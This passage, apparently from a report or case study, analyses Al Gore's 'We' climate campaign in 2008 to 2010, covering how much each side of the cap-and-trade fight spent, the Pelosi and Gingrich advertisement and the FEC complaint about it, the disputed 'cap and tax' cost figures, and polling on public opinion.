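| Sierra Club | $1.8 | National Association of Manufacturers | $4.5 |
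| | | Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | $3.7 |
| **Total** | **$47.7** | **Total** | **$167** |

The opponents' total is three and a half times the supporters', but much of it had nothing to do with climate change. Health insurers gave the Chamber $86 million to fight health care reform, and a good part of the Chamber's advertising was on that subject. Without the Chamber, the opponents' total is still $96 million, twice the supporters'. The Petroleum Institute also advertised on other subjects, such as taxes on oil companies.

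The table also leaves out Clean Energy Works, the supporters' coalition that formed after the House vote, because Nisbet could not get full figures for its advertising. Neither column includes the oil companies' own advertisements. In the first ten months of 2010, ExxonMobil spent $29 million on advertising, Shell $10 million and Chevron $7 million, largely to present themselves as responsible companies. Nisbet thinks such advertisements can make a law seem less necessary without mentioning it.

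The trade associations kept spending after the bill failed. Brown University (2020) found that between 2008 and 2017 the fossil fuel associations spent more than 15 times as much on public relations as the leading renewable energy associations. This comparison leaves out environmental groups like the Alliance, so it exaggerates the imbalance in the whole debate. But it shows how much an opponent with a permanent source of income can spend. The Petroleum Institute could rely on an industry with profits to protect, while the Alliance had to persuade its donors again every year.

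### Who outspent whom

Environmentalists usually blamed the bill's defeat on fossil fuel industry money, and Nisbet's report caused a quarrel because it seemed to contradict them. Nisbet estimated that in 2009 environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy, while the opposing conservative groups and trade associations spent $259 million. He wrote that the push for cap and trade "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history".

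Robert Brulle, a sociologist at Drexel University whom Nisbet had paid to review the report, took his name off it and returned the fee. He told Joe Romm, who described the dispute in Grist, that Nisbet's own data contradicted his summary. Romm also traced how the claim about spending became stronger as it was repeated. In the body of the report, the environmental movement had made "sizable gains in closing the spending gap". According to the summary, it had closed the gap, and according to the headline of the press release, it "Held Spending Edge over Opponents". A New York Times blogger then posted the press release under the headline "Greens Far Outspent Fossil Fans".

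Romm wrote for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that lobbied for the bill, so he was not a neutral critic. But readers can easily use Nisbet's tables to check the objections that he, Brulle and others raised.

Most organisations do not report how much they spend on climate policy, so Nisbet estimated it. He counted 10 percent of the budgets of most conservative think tanks, a quarter of the Chamber's and half of the Petroleum Institute's. For environmental groups, he used their own published figures where available and estimates otherwise. The result depends heavily on a few of these choices. If all of the Petroleum Institute's spending and half of the Chamber's had concerned climate and energy, the opponents' total would be $409 million, more than the environmentalists'.

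The environmental total also includes money that did little for the bill. About $10 million came from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which did not support cap and trade. Another $34 million came from ClimateWorks and the Greentech Action Fund, which finance other organisations, so some of it may be counted again in the accounts of the groups they paid. Much of the rest went on working out how the law should work. Nisbet had assumed that the World Wildlife Fund spent 10 percent of its money, or $22 million, on climate and energy. In a later post on Grist, Romm quotes a researcher, Thomas Webler, who checked the fund's tax return and found that most of its programme money went on protecting wildlife and habitats, leaving only about $20 million for public education on all subjects. Webler was probably right about the fund, but a few million dollars make little difference to the total.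 Nisbet applied the same 10 percent to seven other conservation groups, including the Nature Conservancy, and the eight together account for $78 million. Even without that $78 million, the environmentalists' total would still exceed $300 million.

The lobbying figures are even less reliable. Nisbet credits the bill's supporters with $229 million of lobbying in 2009 and its opponents with $272 million. But $153 million of the supporters' total is what the companies in USCAP spent on all their lobbying that year, whether or not it concerned the bill. ConocoPhillips and BP account for $34 million of that, and ConocoPhillips had come out against the House bill. Nisbet warns that the totals measure each side's capacity for influence, not its spending on the bill. Brulle called even that an "extremely dubious assumption". The environmental groups themselves spent $12.8 million, so the opponents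 outspent them by 21 to 1.

Romm thinks 21 to 1 is too high because the opponents were also lobbying on other issues. He prefers 8 to 1, a ratio from the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in politics. The center compared the oil and gas industry's $175 million in lobbying with $22.4 million from environmental groups. But the industry's total also includes its lobbying on other issues, and the supporters' side leaves out any company that wanted the bill to pass. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each, so nobody can calculate the real ratio.

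The two sides even disagree about who gave more to politicians. Nisbet cites a count in which interest groups that supported the House bill gave members nearly nine times as much as those that opposed it. Romm's reply in Grist cites a researcher at his own think tank's lobbying arm, who found that this count omitted 15 of the 18 organisations that Nisbet himself lists as prominent opponents. In her own count, polluting industries gave almost nine times as much as environmentalists and renewable energy companies. Her count is also lopsided, because it excludes the banks, unions and other interests that supported the bill.

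Romm and Brulle are more convincing on advertising and lobbying, where the bill's opponents outspent its supporters by any reasonable count, though perhaps by less than Romm claims. Nisbet is right that the environmental movement was not poor. He also cites a study of nearly 100 policy disputes by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that the side with fewer resources was no more likely to lose. If that holds for climate policy, even an exact figure for the spending gap would not explain why the bill failed.

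### Money that could not lobby

The groups' tax status mattered more than the size of their budgets. Nisbet estimates that only 19 percent of the environmental groups' climate spending went through organisations that could lobby without limit, compared with 85 percent of their opponents' spending. The environmental groups spent $135 million more on climate overall, but they had $145 million less in unrestricted money, about $75 million compared with $220 million.

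Elsewhere in his report, Nisbet gives the opponents' unrestricted share as two-thirds. This looks like a mistake, because two-thirds is the trade associations' share of the opponents' spending on all issues, and his tables support the higher figure for climate and energy.

The Alliance was more restricted than the movement as a whole. The charity spent 94 percent of the $115 million in the accounts for 2008 and 2009, and the Action Fund spent the other 6 percent. The charity could spend no more than $250,000 a year on asking the public to support a particular bill. In 2009 it spent about $34 million on advertising.

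Donors had a financial reason to prefer the charity. The top rate of federal income tax was then 35 percent, so a deductible gift of $1 million could cost a wealthy donor as little as $650,000. The same gift to the Action Fund cost the full $1 million. The tax code made general persuasion cheaper to fund than work to pass a bill, which the campaign needed once Waxman and Markey had introduced theirs. The Action Fund's $11 million in 2009 suggests that the Alliance understood the problem, but by then the charity had spent $67 million.

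### Gore's investments

Critics accused Gore of having a personal stake in the campaign. The day after the launch, *$300 Million of Hot Air from Al Gore* (2008), a blog post from the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, called the advertisements "propaganda". Gore was chairman of Generation Investment Management, a London firm that invested in environmentally friendly businesses. On the day the first advertisement ran, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported a claim by Matthew Vadum, an editor at the think tank, that the firm had considerable influence over groups that traded carbon credits. If the campaign persuaded Americans to accept emissions trading, Vadum wrote, Gore would be "uniquely positioned to cash in".

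Richard Campbell, a spokesman for the firm, called this a "nonsense story" and said that neither Gore nor anyone else on its board would make money from the growth of carbon trading.

Campbell's denial answers only the charge about carbon trading. Even if the firm owned no part of a carbon market, a law that made fossil fuels more expensive would presumably have helped some of the environmentally friendly businesses it invested in. That is weak evidence about Gore's motives, since he had written a book on the environment in 1992, long before the firm existed, and he gave the Alliance his profits from the film. But the charge could do damage even if it was false, because it gave people who already distrusted him a reason to dismiss the advertisements as a sales pitch. A donor with shares in AI companies would be open to the same attack.

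## Choosing the message and the messengers

The Alliance spent most of its money on television, and its first advertisements asked Americans to set party loyalties aside. In one from April 2008, a Republican and a Democrat sat together on a couch and agreed that the country had to act. By September, a narrator was accusing "big oil" of having a lock on the government. Viewers learned little from either approach about the law that the campaign eventually supported, while the law's opponents said it would cost every family $3,100 a year.

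### The agency's plan

The Martin Agency, which also made advertisements for the insurer GEICO and the delivery company UPS, designed the campaign. Its planning director, Mark Williams, explained the reasoning to the marketing blogger Wigder in *An Interview with Mark Williams*. Williams believed that most Americans already accepted that the climate crisis was real, but did nothing because the problem seemed almost paralysingly large and they did not know how to get involved. He also thought they were tired of partisan bickering. So the agency added optimism to the urgency, and built the campaign on the idea that people could solve the problem if they put their differences aside.

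Williams wanted the couch to become an icon for coming together. He also aimed the campaign at "influencers", by which he meant people who start conversations among those they know. Every advertisement sent viewers to a website where they could sign petitions and leave an email address.

The plan depended on Williams being right about what Americans already believed. Wigder introduced the interview with an ACNielsen survey from six months after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*. North Americans were the least aware of global warming, and the least concerned about it, among respondents in 46 markets. Both men could be right, since people can accept that a problem exists and hardly think about it. But Williams treated partisanship as an outside annoyance to the public, when many viewers were partisans themselves and would have to give something up to set their differences aside.

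The Alliance planned the order of its messages, according to its list of frequently asked questions, which is attached to Judicial Watch's *Complaint against Rep. Nancy Pelosi and the Alliance for Climate Protection* (2008). The first advertisements would call for unity and American leadership, the next would repeat that people had to cooperate across party lines, and the campaign would discuss specific solutions only after that. The Alliance wanted a "cultural shift" and said the campaign was "not about supporting a particular bill or resolution".

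### From Normandy to the couch

In the first spot, a narrator recalled the Normandy landings, the civil rights movement and the moon landing, and presented climate change as the next task of that kind. Rasmussen Reports' *Early Response to Al Gore's New Global Warming Ad* describes a test on 611 people, divided almost equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Their reactions diverged, particularly between the parties, when the narrator turned from history to global warming. The test captured only immediate reactions to one advertisement, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. But the split was a bad sign for a campaign that hoped people's goodwill toward shared history would extend to action on climate change.

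In *Greens And Reds*, New Republic writer Olopade wondered how many of the viewers who lost interest really rejected the message and how many were "just walking the party line". Olopade suspected that Gore would need prominent Republican converts.

On February 11, 2008, Gore telephoned Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican who had been Speaker in the 1990s, and asked them to appear together in an ad. The Alliance also paired Al Sharpton, a liberal civil rights activist, with Pat Robertson, a conservative television evangelist. Both ads ran in the second half of April.

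Pelosi and Gingrich sat on a small couch in front of the Capitol. She said they didn't always agree, and he replied that they did agree that "our country must take action to address climate change". She called for cleaner energy, and fast. He said that if enough people demanded action from their leaders, "we can spark the innovation we need". Pelosi then gave the website's address.

Neither Pelosi nor Gingrich mentioned a limit on emissions, a carbon price or a law. Pelosi's staff had asked for "more substance about the issue", and the agency revised the script, but Gingrich could still oppose every climate bill in Congress without contradicting anything he said in the final version. Pelosi's spokesman also removed a line in which Gingrich called her "Nancy", although she still called him "Newt".

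The *First General Counsel's Report* (2009), prepared by Federal Election Commission lawyers for an election-law case about the spot, puts the cost of the Pelosi and Gingrich advertisements at $1,139,896 for television and print. Their share of the budget, also given in the report, implies that this whole phase of the campaign cost about $11 million. The Alliance bought only national airtime and did not target particular states. That made sense for a campaign meant to change the national mood, but it meant paying to reach San Francisco and Boston as well as the coal states whose senators would later decide the bill.

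### Repower America, "big oil" and "clean coal"

After Gore's speech in July 2008, the Alliance promoted his goal of carbon-free electricity within ten years. Time magazine described ads in which Americans from around the country built a wind turbine together while a narrator spoke of the need to "repower America". Others showed solar plants. The magazine's writer was glad to see no polar bears and thought the campaign was right to promote solutions. But petrol was expensive that year, and many voters preferred John McCain's call for more offshore drilling to Barack Obama's plans for alternative energy.

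The ten-year goal was the campaign's most specific demand so far, but Congress was unlikely to pass any law that matched it. The 2009 House bill, which called for a 17 percent cut in emissions by 2020, might have disappointed a viewer whom the Repower advertisements had convinced.

In September the Alliance produced a much angrier ad. Over pictures of windmills and refineries, the narrator asked why the country was still stuck with dirty, expensive energy, and answered that "big oil" was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block the alternatives. The script ended with a parody of the disclaimer in candidates' ads. It also used Obama's campaign slogan, "change", to describe breaking the industry's hold on government.

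The Alliance wanted to show this spot during ABC's *20/20* on September 26, but ABC refused. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *ABC Declines Renewable Power Ad* (2008), ABC publicly cited its policy on controversial issues. Privately, it told the campaign that ads could show national buildings only incidentally, and asked it to replace a shot of the Capitol that lasted about a second. The Alliance's spokeswoman called the complaint "ridiculous" and pointed out that ABC accepted ads from oil and coal companies. Those ads mostly promoted the companies without attacking anyone, so ABC had some grounds for treating them differently, but that had little to do with its objection to the Capitol shot. CNN, MSNBC and CBS all ran the spot.

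ABC may have helped the Alliance. By October 10 more than 186,000 people had used the campaign's website to send the network a protest, equal to about an eighth of the 1.5 million supporters the campaign claimed that autumn. Unlike the couch ad, the accusation against the oil industry gave people something to be angry about and someone to write to.

The advertisements against "clean coal" followed in December. The coal industry was promoting its fuel as clean, and its main advertising group was sponsoring CNN's election coverage. The Alliance and its partners replied that clean coal did not exist yet, because American power stations were not capturing their carbon dioxide on a commercial scale. The film-makers Joel and Ethan Coen directed one spot, in which a salesman demonstrates a "clean coal" air freshener that fills a family's home with black dust.

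Over nine months, the campaign's opponent became much easier to identify. This also made the campaign harder for Republicans to join, because their party was calling for more drilling.

### Why a paired endorsement should work

Few people have time to study how emissions permits work, but they can notice which politicians and public figures support a policy and follow those they trust. Political scientists call such a signal an elite cue. A cue can also turn people against an idea when they dislike the person supporting it.

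Cues can replace thought about the issue almost entirely. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how, for many Americans, climate change turned from a "hard" issue, which seems to demand technical knowledge, into an "easy" one. People react to easy issues out of habit and loyalty, and new information makes little difference.

The couch advertisements were a sensible response to this problem. A conservative who heard only Democrats talk about the climate would reasonably conclude that it was a Democratic cause. Gingrich had led the Republicans when they won the House in 1994, so his support was evidence to the contrary. It was also more believable than Pelosi's, because he seemed to have little to gain by agreeing with her.

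For the cue to work, though, Gingrich had to keep supporting the cause, other Republican leaders had to not contradict him, and conservatives had to pay more attention to him than to Pelosi. Using one party leader alone, as some later advertising experiments with trusted messengers did, avoids the last problem. The Alliance accepted that risk to show the two sides agreeing.

### Gingrich changes his mind

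Gingrich's endorsement weakened within months. In summer 2008 he began campaigning for almost unlimited oil drilling, and Time's writer concluded that Gingrich had never really supported the "We" campaign's goals.

By 2011 Gingrich was running for president and had disavowed the couch advertisement. Moorhead (2011), in *Attack ad says Newt Gingrich aligned with Dems on global warming*, quotes him calling it "probably the dumbest single thing I've ever done". That December, Restore Our Future, a group supporting his rival Mitt Romney, ran a television advertisement against him in Iowa and Florida. The narrator listed his "baggage", including a $300,000 ethics fine, and added that he had "teamed with Nancy Pelosi and Al Gore on global warming". Moorhead, who wrote for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the global warming claim true. Gore said he was grateful to Gingrich for making the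 original advertisement and sorry that Gingrich had changed his position.

Gore doesn't appear in the couch spot, and neither Pelosi nor Gingrich mentions him. Romney's supporters brought his name back because they knew how Republican primary voters would react.

Gingrich said, in remarks reproduced in Scientific American's *On the Loveseat*, that Pelosi had become so "radioactive" that conservatives who saw the two of them together thought it was crazy "and so they never heard your message". He was trying to win a Republican nomination, so he had a strong reason to blame Pelosi, but his explanation fits the theory of cues. If he was right, he might have done more good by appearing alone.

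None of this can explain why the climate bill failed, since the Senate had dropped it more than a year earlier. It is better evidence of the political harm a Republican could expect from helping. Even that harm was limited, because Gingrich was leading or tied for the lead in the race when the attack advertisement ran. But a Republican senator considering a similar appearance in 2011 would have noticed that opponents were still using the spot against Gingrich after three years. The Alliance had no way to reward or protect such a senator.

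### The complaint about the Pelosi spot

The spot also got the Alliance into legal trouble. American election law bans corporations, including non-profit ones, from contributing to candidates for Congress. Regardless of motive, an advertisement can count as a contribution if an outside group pays for it, the candidate helps make it or agrees to its being made, and it appears in the candidate's district within 90 days of a primary. Pelosi faced a primary in San Francisco on June 3, 2008, and the spot first ran 47 days before it. Her voters could see the spot because the Alliance had bought national airtime.

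Newspapers began quoting lawyers about the problem in May. On May 27 the Alliance reported itself to the FEC, said any violation was inadvertent and asked to settle. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, filed its complaint a few days later.

The FEC's lawyers concluded in March 2009 that the spot met every part of the test. They recommended that the commissioners find reason to believe that the Alliance had made an illegal contribution and that Pelosi had accepted it. The commissioners disagreed about what to do, but by May they had voted 5–0 to dismiss the case without a penalty, according to the FEC's *MUR #6020*. They did not rule that the spot was legal. Walther, Petersen and colleagues explained in *Statement of Reasons* that the Alliance had chosen Pelosi to draw attention to an issue, not to help her win, and that the case was a low priority.

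In a separate opinion, *Statement of Reasons*, three of the five, Petersen, Hunter and McGahn, called any violation "at most" technical. They pointed out that the rules, oddly, exempt advertisements in which a candidate asks for donations to a charity. The spot would have been allowed if Pelosi had ended it by asking viewers for money instead of sending them to a website.

The Alliance was not punished, but it spent a year answering questions about whether its campaign, which had promised to be nonpartisan, had helped the Democratic Speaker's re-election. It could have avoided this by choosing a retired Democrat or by airing the ad after the primary.

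### Was Gore the wrong messenger?

In 2006 and 2007, 58 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of Gore, according to Nisbet. By 2010 that had fallen to 44 percent, similar to the ratings of George W. Bush (45 percent) and Sarah Palin (44 percent), two of the country's most divisive Republicans. Nisbet holds Gore partly responsible for the split between the parties over climate change. Gore worked hard to explain the science, but he also attacked Republicans, campaigned for Democratic candidates and worked with MoveOn, a liberal campaign group. Meanwhile, he remained the person the public most associated with both climate science and climate policy.

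The fall in Gore's ratings does not show that he harmed the cause. Republicans may have turned against him because they were turning against climate policy. Nisbet himself attributes much of the decline in public concern to rising unemployment.

Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, offer better evidence that Democratic messengers can backfire. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to track climate scepticism every quarter from 2001 to 2014 and every year from 1986 to 2014, and compared it with the climate messages in the news, which they measured by automated text analysis. When Democratic politicians spoke up for climate science more often, scepticism among Republican voters later rose. According to Big Think's summary, changes in opinion did not predict changes in the politicians' messages, so the politicians were apparently not just reacting to the public.

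Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from either a Republican or a Democrat. Republican voters moved towards the views of Republican politicians and away from those of Democratic politicians. Democratic voters showed no consistent reaction, but most already accepted the science and had little room to move. The researchers acknowledge this limitation in remarks quoted by ZME Science (2020).

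These results do not settle the argument about Gore. The polls and news reports show which change came first, but something else, such as an approaching vote on a climate bill, could have both put Democrats in the news and alarmed Republicans. The study concerns Democratic politicians in general, so it can't isolate Gore's contribution, let alone the We campaign's. The experiment suggests that Gingrich should have attracted Republicans and Pelosi should have repelled them, but it used one party's cue at a time and did not test how people respond when the two appear together.

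It is also uncertain which politicians mattered most. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news had no effect on their views about evolution. This supports the idea that political messages create climate doubt, but those messages could just as well have come from Republicans. Merkley and Stecula argue that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign by industry and its conservative allies directly reached or swayed the public. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* presents their case alongside replies from critics.

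Republican politicians had moved away from Democrats on environmental issues long before the We campaign. Skocpol uses scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. More than three quarters of that growth came before 2000. Gore was vice president for most of the 1990s and may have contributed to it, but his campaign had not yet begun.

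Republican voters had moved much less than Republican politicians. Between 2002 and 2006, supporters of both parties became more likely to say the government spent too little on the environment. So a bipartisan message had an audience when the Alliance began, even though few Republican politicians were left to deliver it.

Gore probably limited how far that message could spread among Republicans, and the Alliance's bipartisan ads couldn't change who had founded it. But it is hard to imagine the campaign without him. He provided early money and worldwide attention, and Gingrich agreed to take part because Gore asked him. A less famous founder might have offended fewer conservatives, but might also have been unable to get any of them on television.

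### "Cap and tax"

Opponents of the bill called it "cap and tax" and told families what it would cost them. On March 24, 2009, House Republicans said that Obama wanted a "light switch tax" of $3,128 a year on every household. The Republican National Committee rounded the figure in a fundraising e-mail and broke it down to $260 a month.

*GOP full of hot air about Obama's "light switch tax"* (Lane, 2009) traced the number to a misreading of a 2007 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT economists had estimated that a cap-and-trade programme could raise $366 billion in a year, and the Republicans divided that by 117 million households.

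John Reilly, who co-wrote the study, told Lane that the result was "wrong in so many ways it's hard to begin". The $366 billion was the price of the permits, not the cost of cutting emissions, and the government could return that money to households. Reilly had explained the mistake to a caller from the House Republicans on March 20, four days before they published the figure.

John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, replied that Democrats would spend the money rather than give it back. No one could be certain what Congress would do, and households would be worse off if they paid higher bills while the government spent the proceeds elsewhere. But even if Boehner was right, the figure did not accurately describe the bill that the House passed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that bill's gross cost, before any money was returned, at about $890 per household in 2020.

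Reilly then weakened the correction by changing his own number. He first told Boehner the cost was about $340 per family, then found an error and raised it to about $800. *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, used the correction to argue that the true cost could exceed $3,900, apparently by adding Reilly's $800 to the original $3,128.

Other estimates were lower than the Republicans' figure but varied widely, as D'Angelo Gore of FactCheck.org showed in *Cap-and-Trade Cost Inflation* (2009):

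| Estimate | Cost per household per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| House Republicans | $3,128 | All permit revenue in the MIT study, divided by the number of households |
| Congressional Budget Office, March 2009 | $1,600 | Higher prices from a 15 percent cut in emissions, before any rebates |
| Heritage Foundation | More than $1,500 | Direct energy costs by 2035 for a family of four, under a draft of the House bill |
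| Reilly, corrected | About $800 | Higher prices, the cost of saving energy, and lower wages and returns |
| EPA | $98 to $140 | Net cost under the draft, if households get most of the revenue back |

Even the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the bill, estimated the cost at about half the Republicans' figure. But the Republicans' figure was easy to remember, and a viewer looking for the real cost would have found four other estimates, each with its own assumptions.

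The corrections had little effect on the politicians. In *This is Getting Ridiculous*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, Parry (2009) complained that Representative Marsha Blackburn was still warning of bills of up to $3,100 on June 26, the day of the House vote. Her colleague Phil Gingrey spoke of a "Pelosi global warming tax" of almost $3,000 per family. Pelosi had sat beside Gingrich a year earlier to show that climate change was not a partisan issue, but Republicans were now using her name to argue against the bill.

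### What the advertisements left out

Skocpol thinks the opponents did better because they talked about people's lives. In her view, the climate advertisements rarely identified an enemy beyond unspecified "polluters" and avoided policy details. A viewer who had just lost a job could not learn from them how the law would help. HCAN, the health reform coalition, had by contrast told people that private insurers were the enemy and that a public plan was the answer.

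She blames the advertisers' use of polling. At an environmental retreat in summer 2008, the Environmental Defense Fund's communications director reported that people cared more about jobs, petrol prices and their families than about the climate. The campaigners responded with general talk of "green jobs" and energy independence, though they could have asked for a law that directly helped those families. The later Clean Energy Works coalition promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", which could describe almost any energy policy.

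Her criticism fits the couch advertisements well, but it is less fair to those of the following autumn and winter, which openly attacked the oil and coal industries. Those attacks caused other difficulties, because environmental groups that also supported a cap were privately bargaining over the terms of a bill with BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips, their fellow members of USCAP.

There were good reasons not to endorse a bill in 2008. The Waxman-Markey bill did not exist until the following year. A cap-and-trade bill from Senators Joe Lieberman and John Warner came before the Senate in 2008 but did badly. Endorsing it would have tied a three-year campaign to a losing bill, and might have driven away Gingrich and partners such as the Girl Scouts.

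Tax law was an even stronger reason. As a charity, the Alliance could spend only $250,000 a year on urging people to contact legislators about a bill, and the Pelosi and Gingrich advertisements alone cost more than four times that. If Pelosi and Gingrich had asked viewers to call their senators about a particular bill, the Alliance would have reached its limit for the year within days.

But the limit applied only to lobbying. As a charity, the Alliance could still have explained who would gain from cleaner energy and who was trying to prevent it. It could probably also have explained why the $3,100 figure was wrong, as long as it did not ask viewers to contact Congress about the bill. The Action Fund could name the bill freely, but it had far less money and also had to pay for organisers.

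The harder problem was deciding what a specific advertisement could promise. The House bill would have had a net cost of about $175 a year per household, or less than 50 cents a day. That is a good answer to the $3,100 claim, but it is still a cost, and only the poorest fifth of households would have gained money overall. Skocpol concedes that the bill was mostly a set of deals among companies, unions and campaign groups, and that the advertisers had few direct benefits to describe. They could have dramatised the danger of climate change instead, but she found that they seldom did.

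## Measuring whether public opinion moved

Americans became less worried about climate change while the We campaign was running. In March 2008, a few weeks before the first advertisement, 66 percent said they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. Three years later 51 percent did, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011). This doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how far concern would have fallen without them.

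The Alliance does not appear to have published any study of whether its advertisements changed people's minds. It counted sign-ups, but many of the people who signed up on a climate website probably already cared about climate change. Anyone judging the campaign's effect on the rest of the public has to use polls that other organisations ran for their own purposes.

### Belief, concern and priority

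Polls on climate change ask separately whether people believe in warming, how much it worries them and where they rank it among other issues.

Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) measured belief by asking people whether they saw "solid evidence" that the earth had warmed in recent decades. It measured concern by asking how serious a problem global warming was, with answers from "very serious" to "not a problem". Gallup's main question was "How much do you personally worry about global warming?" *Global Warming's Six Americas, January 2010* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Roser-Renouf, 2010), by a team from Yale and George Mason universities, asked people whether warming was happening and how sure they were. The trade magazine ISHN (2011) reported Pew's later figures.

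| Percentage of adults who | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | | | | |
| see solid evidence of warming (Pew Research Center) | 71 | 57 | – | 63 |
| say its effects have already begun (Gallup) | 61 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| are very or extremely sure it is happening (Leiserowitz and colleagues) | 52 | – | 34 | – |
| **Concern** | | | | |
| call it a very serious problem (Pew Research Center) | 44 | 47 in May, 35 in October | 32 | 38 |
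| worry a great deal or a fair amount (Gallup) | 66 | 60 | 52 | 51 |
| expect a serious threat in their lifetime (Gallup) | 40 | 38 | 32 | – |
| **Priority** | | | | |
| want it to be a top priority for Washington (Pew Research Center) | 35 | 30 | – | – |

All seven measures fell, but at different times. The share who thought the effects of warming had begun dropped eight points in the campaign's first year. The share who called warming a very serious problem was three points higher in May 2009 than at the launch, then fell twelve points over the next five months. Each Pew poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise may be due to chance, but the fall is much too large to be. During those five months, the House passed its climate bill, Republicans attacked it as "cap and tax" and Tea Party supporters filled town halls.

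Climate change was already near the bottom of people's priorities in 2008, and it stayed there. In January 2009 it ranked last among the 20 issues on Pew's list, although the Alliance had wanted it in the top three. A year later, Leiserowitz and colleagues found that 38 percent of people wanted Congress and the president to give global warming a high or very high priority, while 60 percent wanted the same for clean energy.

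The Alliance had wanted 70 percent of the public to understand that global warming was both solvable and urgent. It came closer on the first point, which was the message in its slogan, "We Can Solve It". In the same survey, 72 percent thought that people could reduce global warming, although only 10 percent expected them to succeed. Urgency was harder to convey, with half the public at least somewhat worried and a quarter thinking that warming was already harming Americans.

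Jon Krosnick of Stanford University, who had polled Americans on the subject since 1993, doubted that belief had fallen so far. In the Washington Examiner's *Poll*, he called Pew's result "implausible", because about 80 percent of the people in his own surveys had consistently said the planet was warming. The wording may explain the difference, since a person who thinks the planet is probably warming may still hesitate to say there is solid evidence. But other pollsters also found a decline. Rabe and Borick (2012) reported in *Fall 2012 National Survey of American Public Opinion on Climate Change* that belief fell from more than 70 percent in autumn 2008 to below 60 percent in spring 2010, and was back at 62 percent by the end of 2011. Belief probably did fall, but the measured size of the drop depends on the question asked.

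### The Six Americas

The Yale and George Mason team also sorted people into six groups, from the Alarmed, who were convinced that global warming was dangerous and wanted action, to the Dismissive, who were equally convinced that it wasn't happening. *Global Warming's Six Americas, June 2010* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2010) repeated the sorting shortly before the Senate gave up on its climate bill.

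| Percentage of adults | Autumn 2008 | January 2010 | June 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| Concerned | 33 | 29 | 28 |
| Cautious | 19 | 27 | 24 |
| Disengaged | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Doubtful | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 7 | 16 | 12 |

The Alarmed were the most likely to call a senator, and there were far fewer of them by the time the Senate was considering its bill. The Dismissive had been less than half as numerous as the Alarmed, but well outnumbered them a little over a year later. Even among the Alarmed, relatively few had volunteered or campaigned for a solution.

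In June 2010, 65 percent of the Cautious and 73 percent of the Disengaged, two groups in the middle, agreed that they could easily change their minds about global warming. An advertisement might persuade such people, but the next one or a cold winter can change their minds back. Yale/George Mason University's *Six Americas, March 2012 and Nov. 2011* (2012) put the Alarmed at 13 percent and the Dismissive at 10 percent, so part of the swing reversed after the We campaign ended.

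### Changes within the parties

Belief in warming fell in both parties, but the Republican decline began before the campaign. Pew Research Center found these percentages who saw solid evidence of warming:

| | January 2007 | April 2008 | October 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 86 | 83 | 75 |
| Independents | 78 | 75 | 53 |
| Republicans | 62 | 49 | 35 |

Almost half of the fall among Republicans had happened by April 2008, when the first advertisements had just gone on air. Independents changed most during the campaign. Some of them may previously have called themselves Republicans.

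Gallup's *Conservatives' Doubts About Global Warming Grow* (2010) contains a hint of such relabelling. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of Americans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell by 11 points overall but by only 6 to 10 points within each party group. Unless rounding explains the difference, the groups must have changed in size or membership. The pattern is clearer by ideology, as the share fell from 50 to 30 percent among conservatives and hardly changed among liberals.

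Opinion also fell steeply in states where the climate bill most needed votes. In the Great Lakes states, which include Indiana, Michigan and Ohio, Pew found that belief dropped from 69 to 49 percent. The Alliance had sent organisers to Indiana and Michigan in March 2009. Opinion might have fallen further without them, because the bill's opponents had good reason to concentrate on the same states.

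### Support for a cap

More Americans supported limiting emissions than opposed it, even after the decline in support. In October 2009, Pew found that 50 percent favoured making companies pay for their emissions even if energy prices rose, while 39 percent were against it. But 55 percent had heard nothing at all about cap and trade. Only 15 percent of Democrats knew that it concerned energy and the environment, compared with 27 percent of Republicans. The people most likely to support the bill knew the least about it, which made it harder to run a campaign that relied on supporters phoning Congress.

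Among the 14 percent who had heard a lot about cap and trade, opponents outnumbered supporters by two to one. Conservative Republicans were the most likely to have heard a lot, so this margin does not show that learning about the bill turned people against it.

Leiserowitz and colleagues tested how household costs affected support for cap and trade. When they described the policy without mentioning these costs, 58 percent supported it. Support fell to between 40 and 43 percent when they then told people that it would raise their energy costs by $15 a month, described in another version as 50 cents a day. When they said instead that every household would receive $180 a year to offset the higher costs, support was between 61 and 66 percent, depending on whether they called the money a rebate or a bonus.

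Fifty cents a day is almost exactly the net cost the Congressional Budget Office estimated for the House bill, so even a truthful advertisement about the cost might have left most viewers opposed. The $180 result supports Skocpol's argument for sending citizens a yearly cheque, although in a real campaign opponents would have told people the cheque would never come.

### Why the fall does not show that the advertisements failed

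The share of Americans who called warming a very serious problem fell nine points between April 2008 and October 2009. The campaign helped if the share would have fallen further without it, say by twelve points, and did harm if the share would have fallen by only six. The polls can't distinguish these cases because the Alliance advertised to the whole country at once, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

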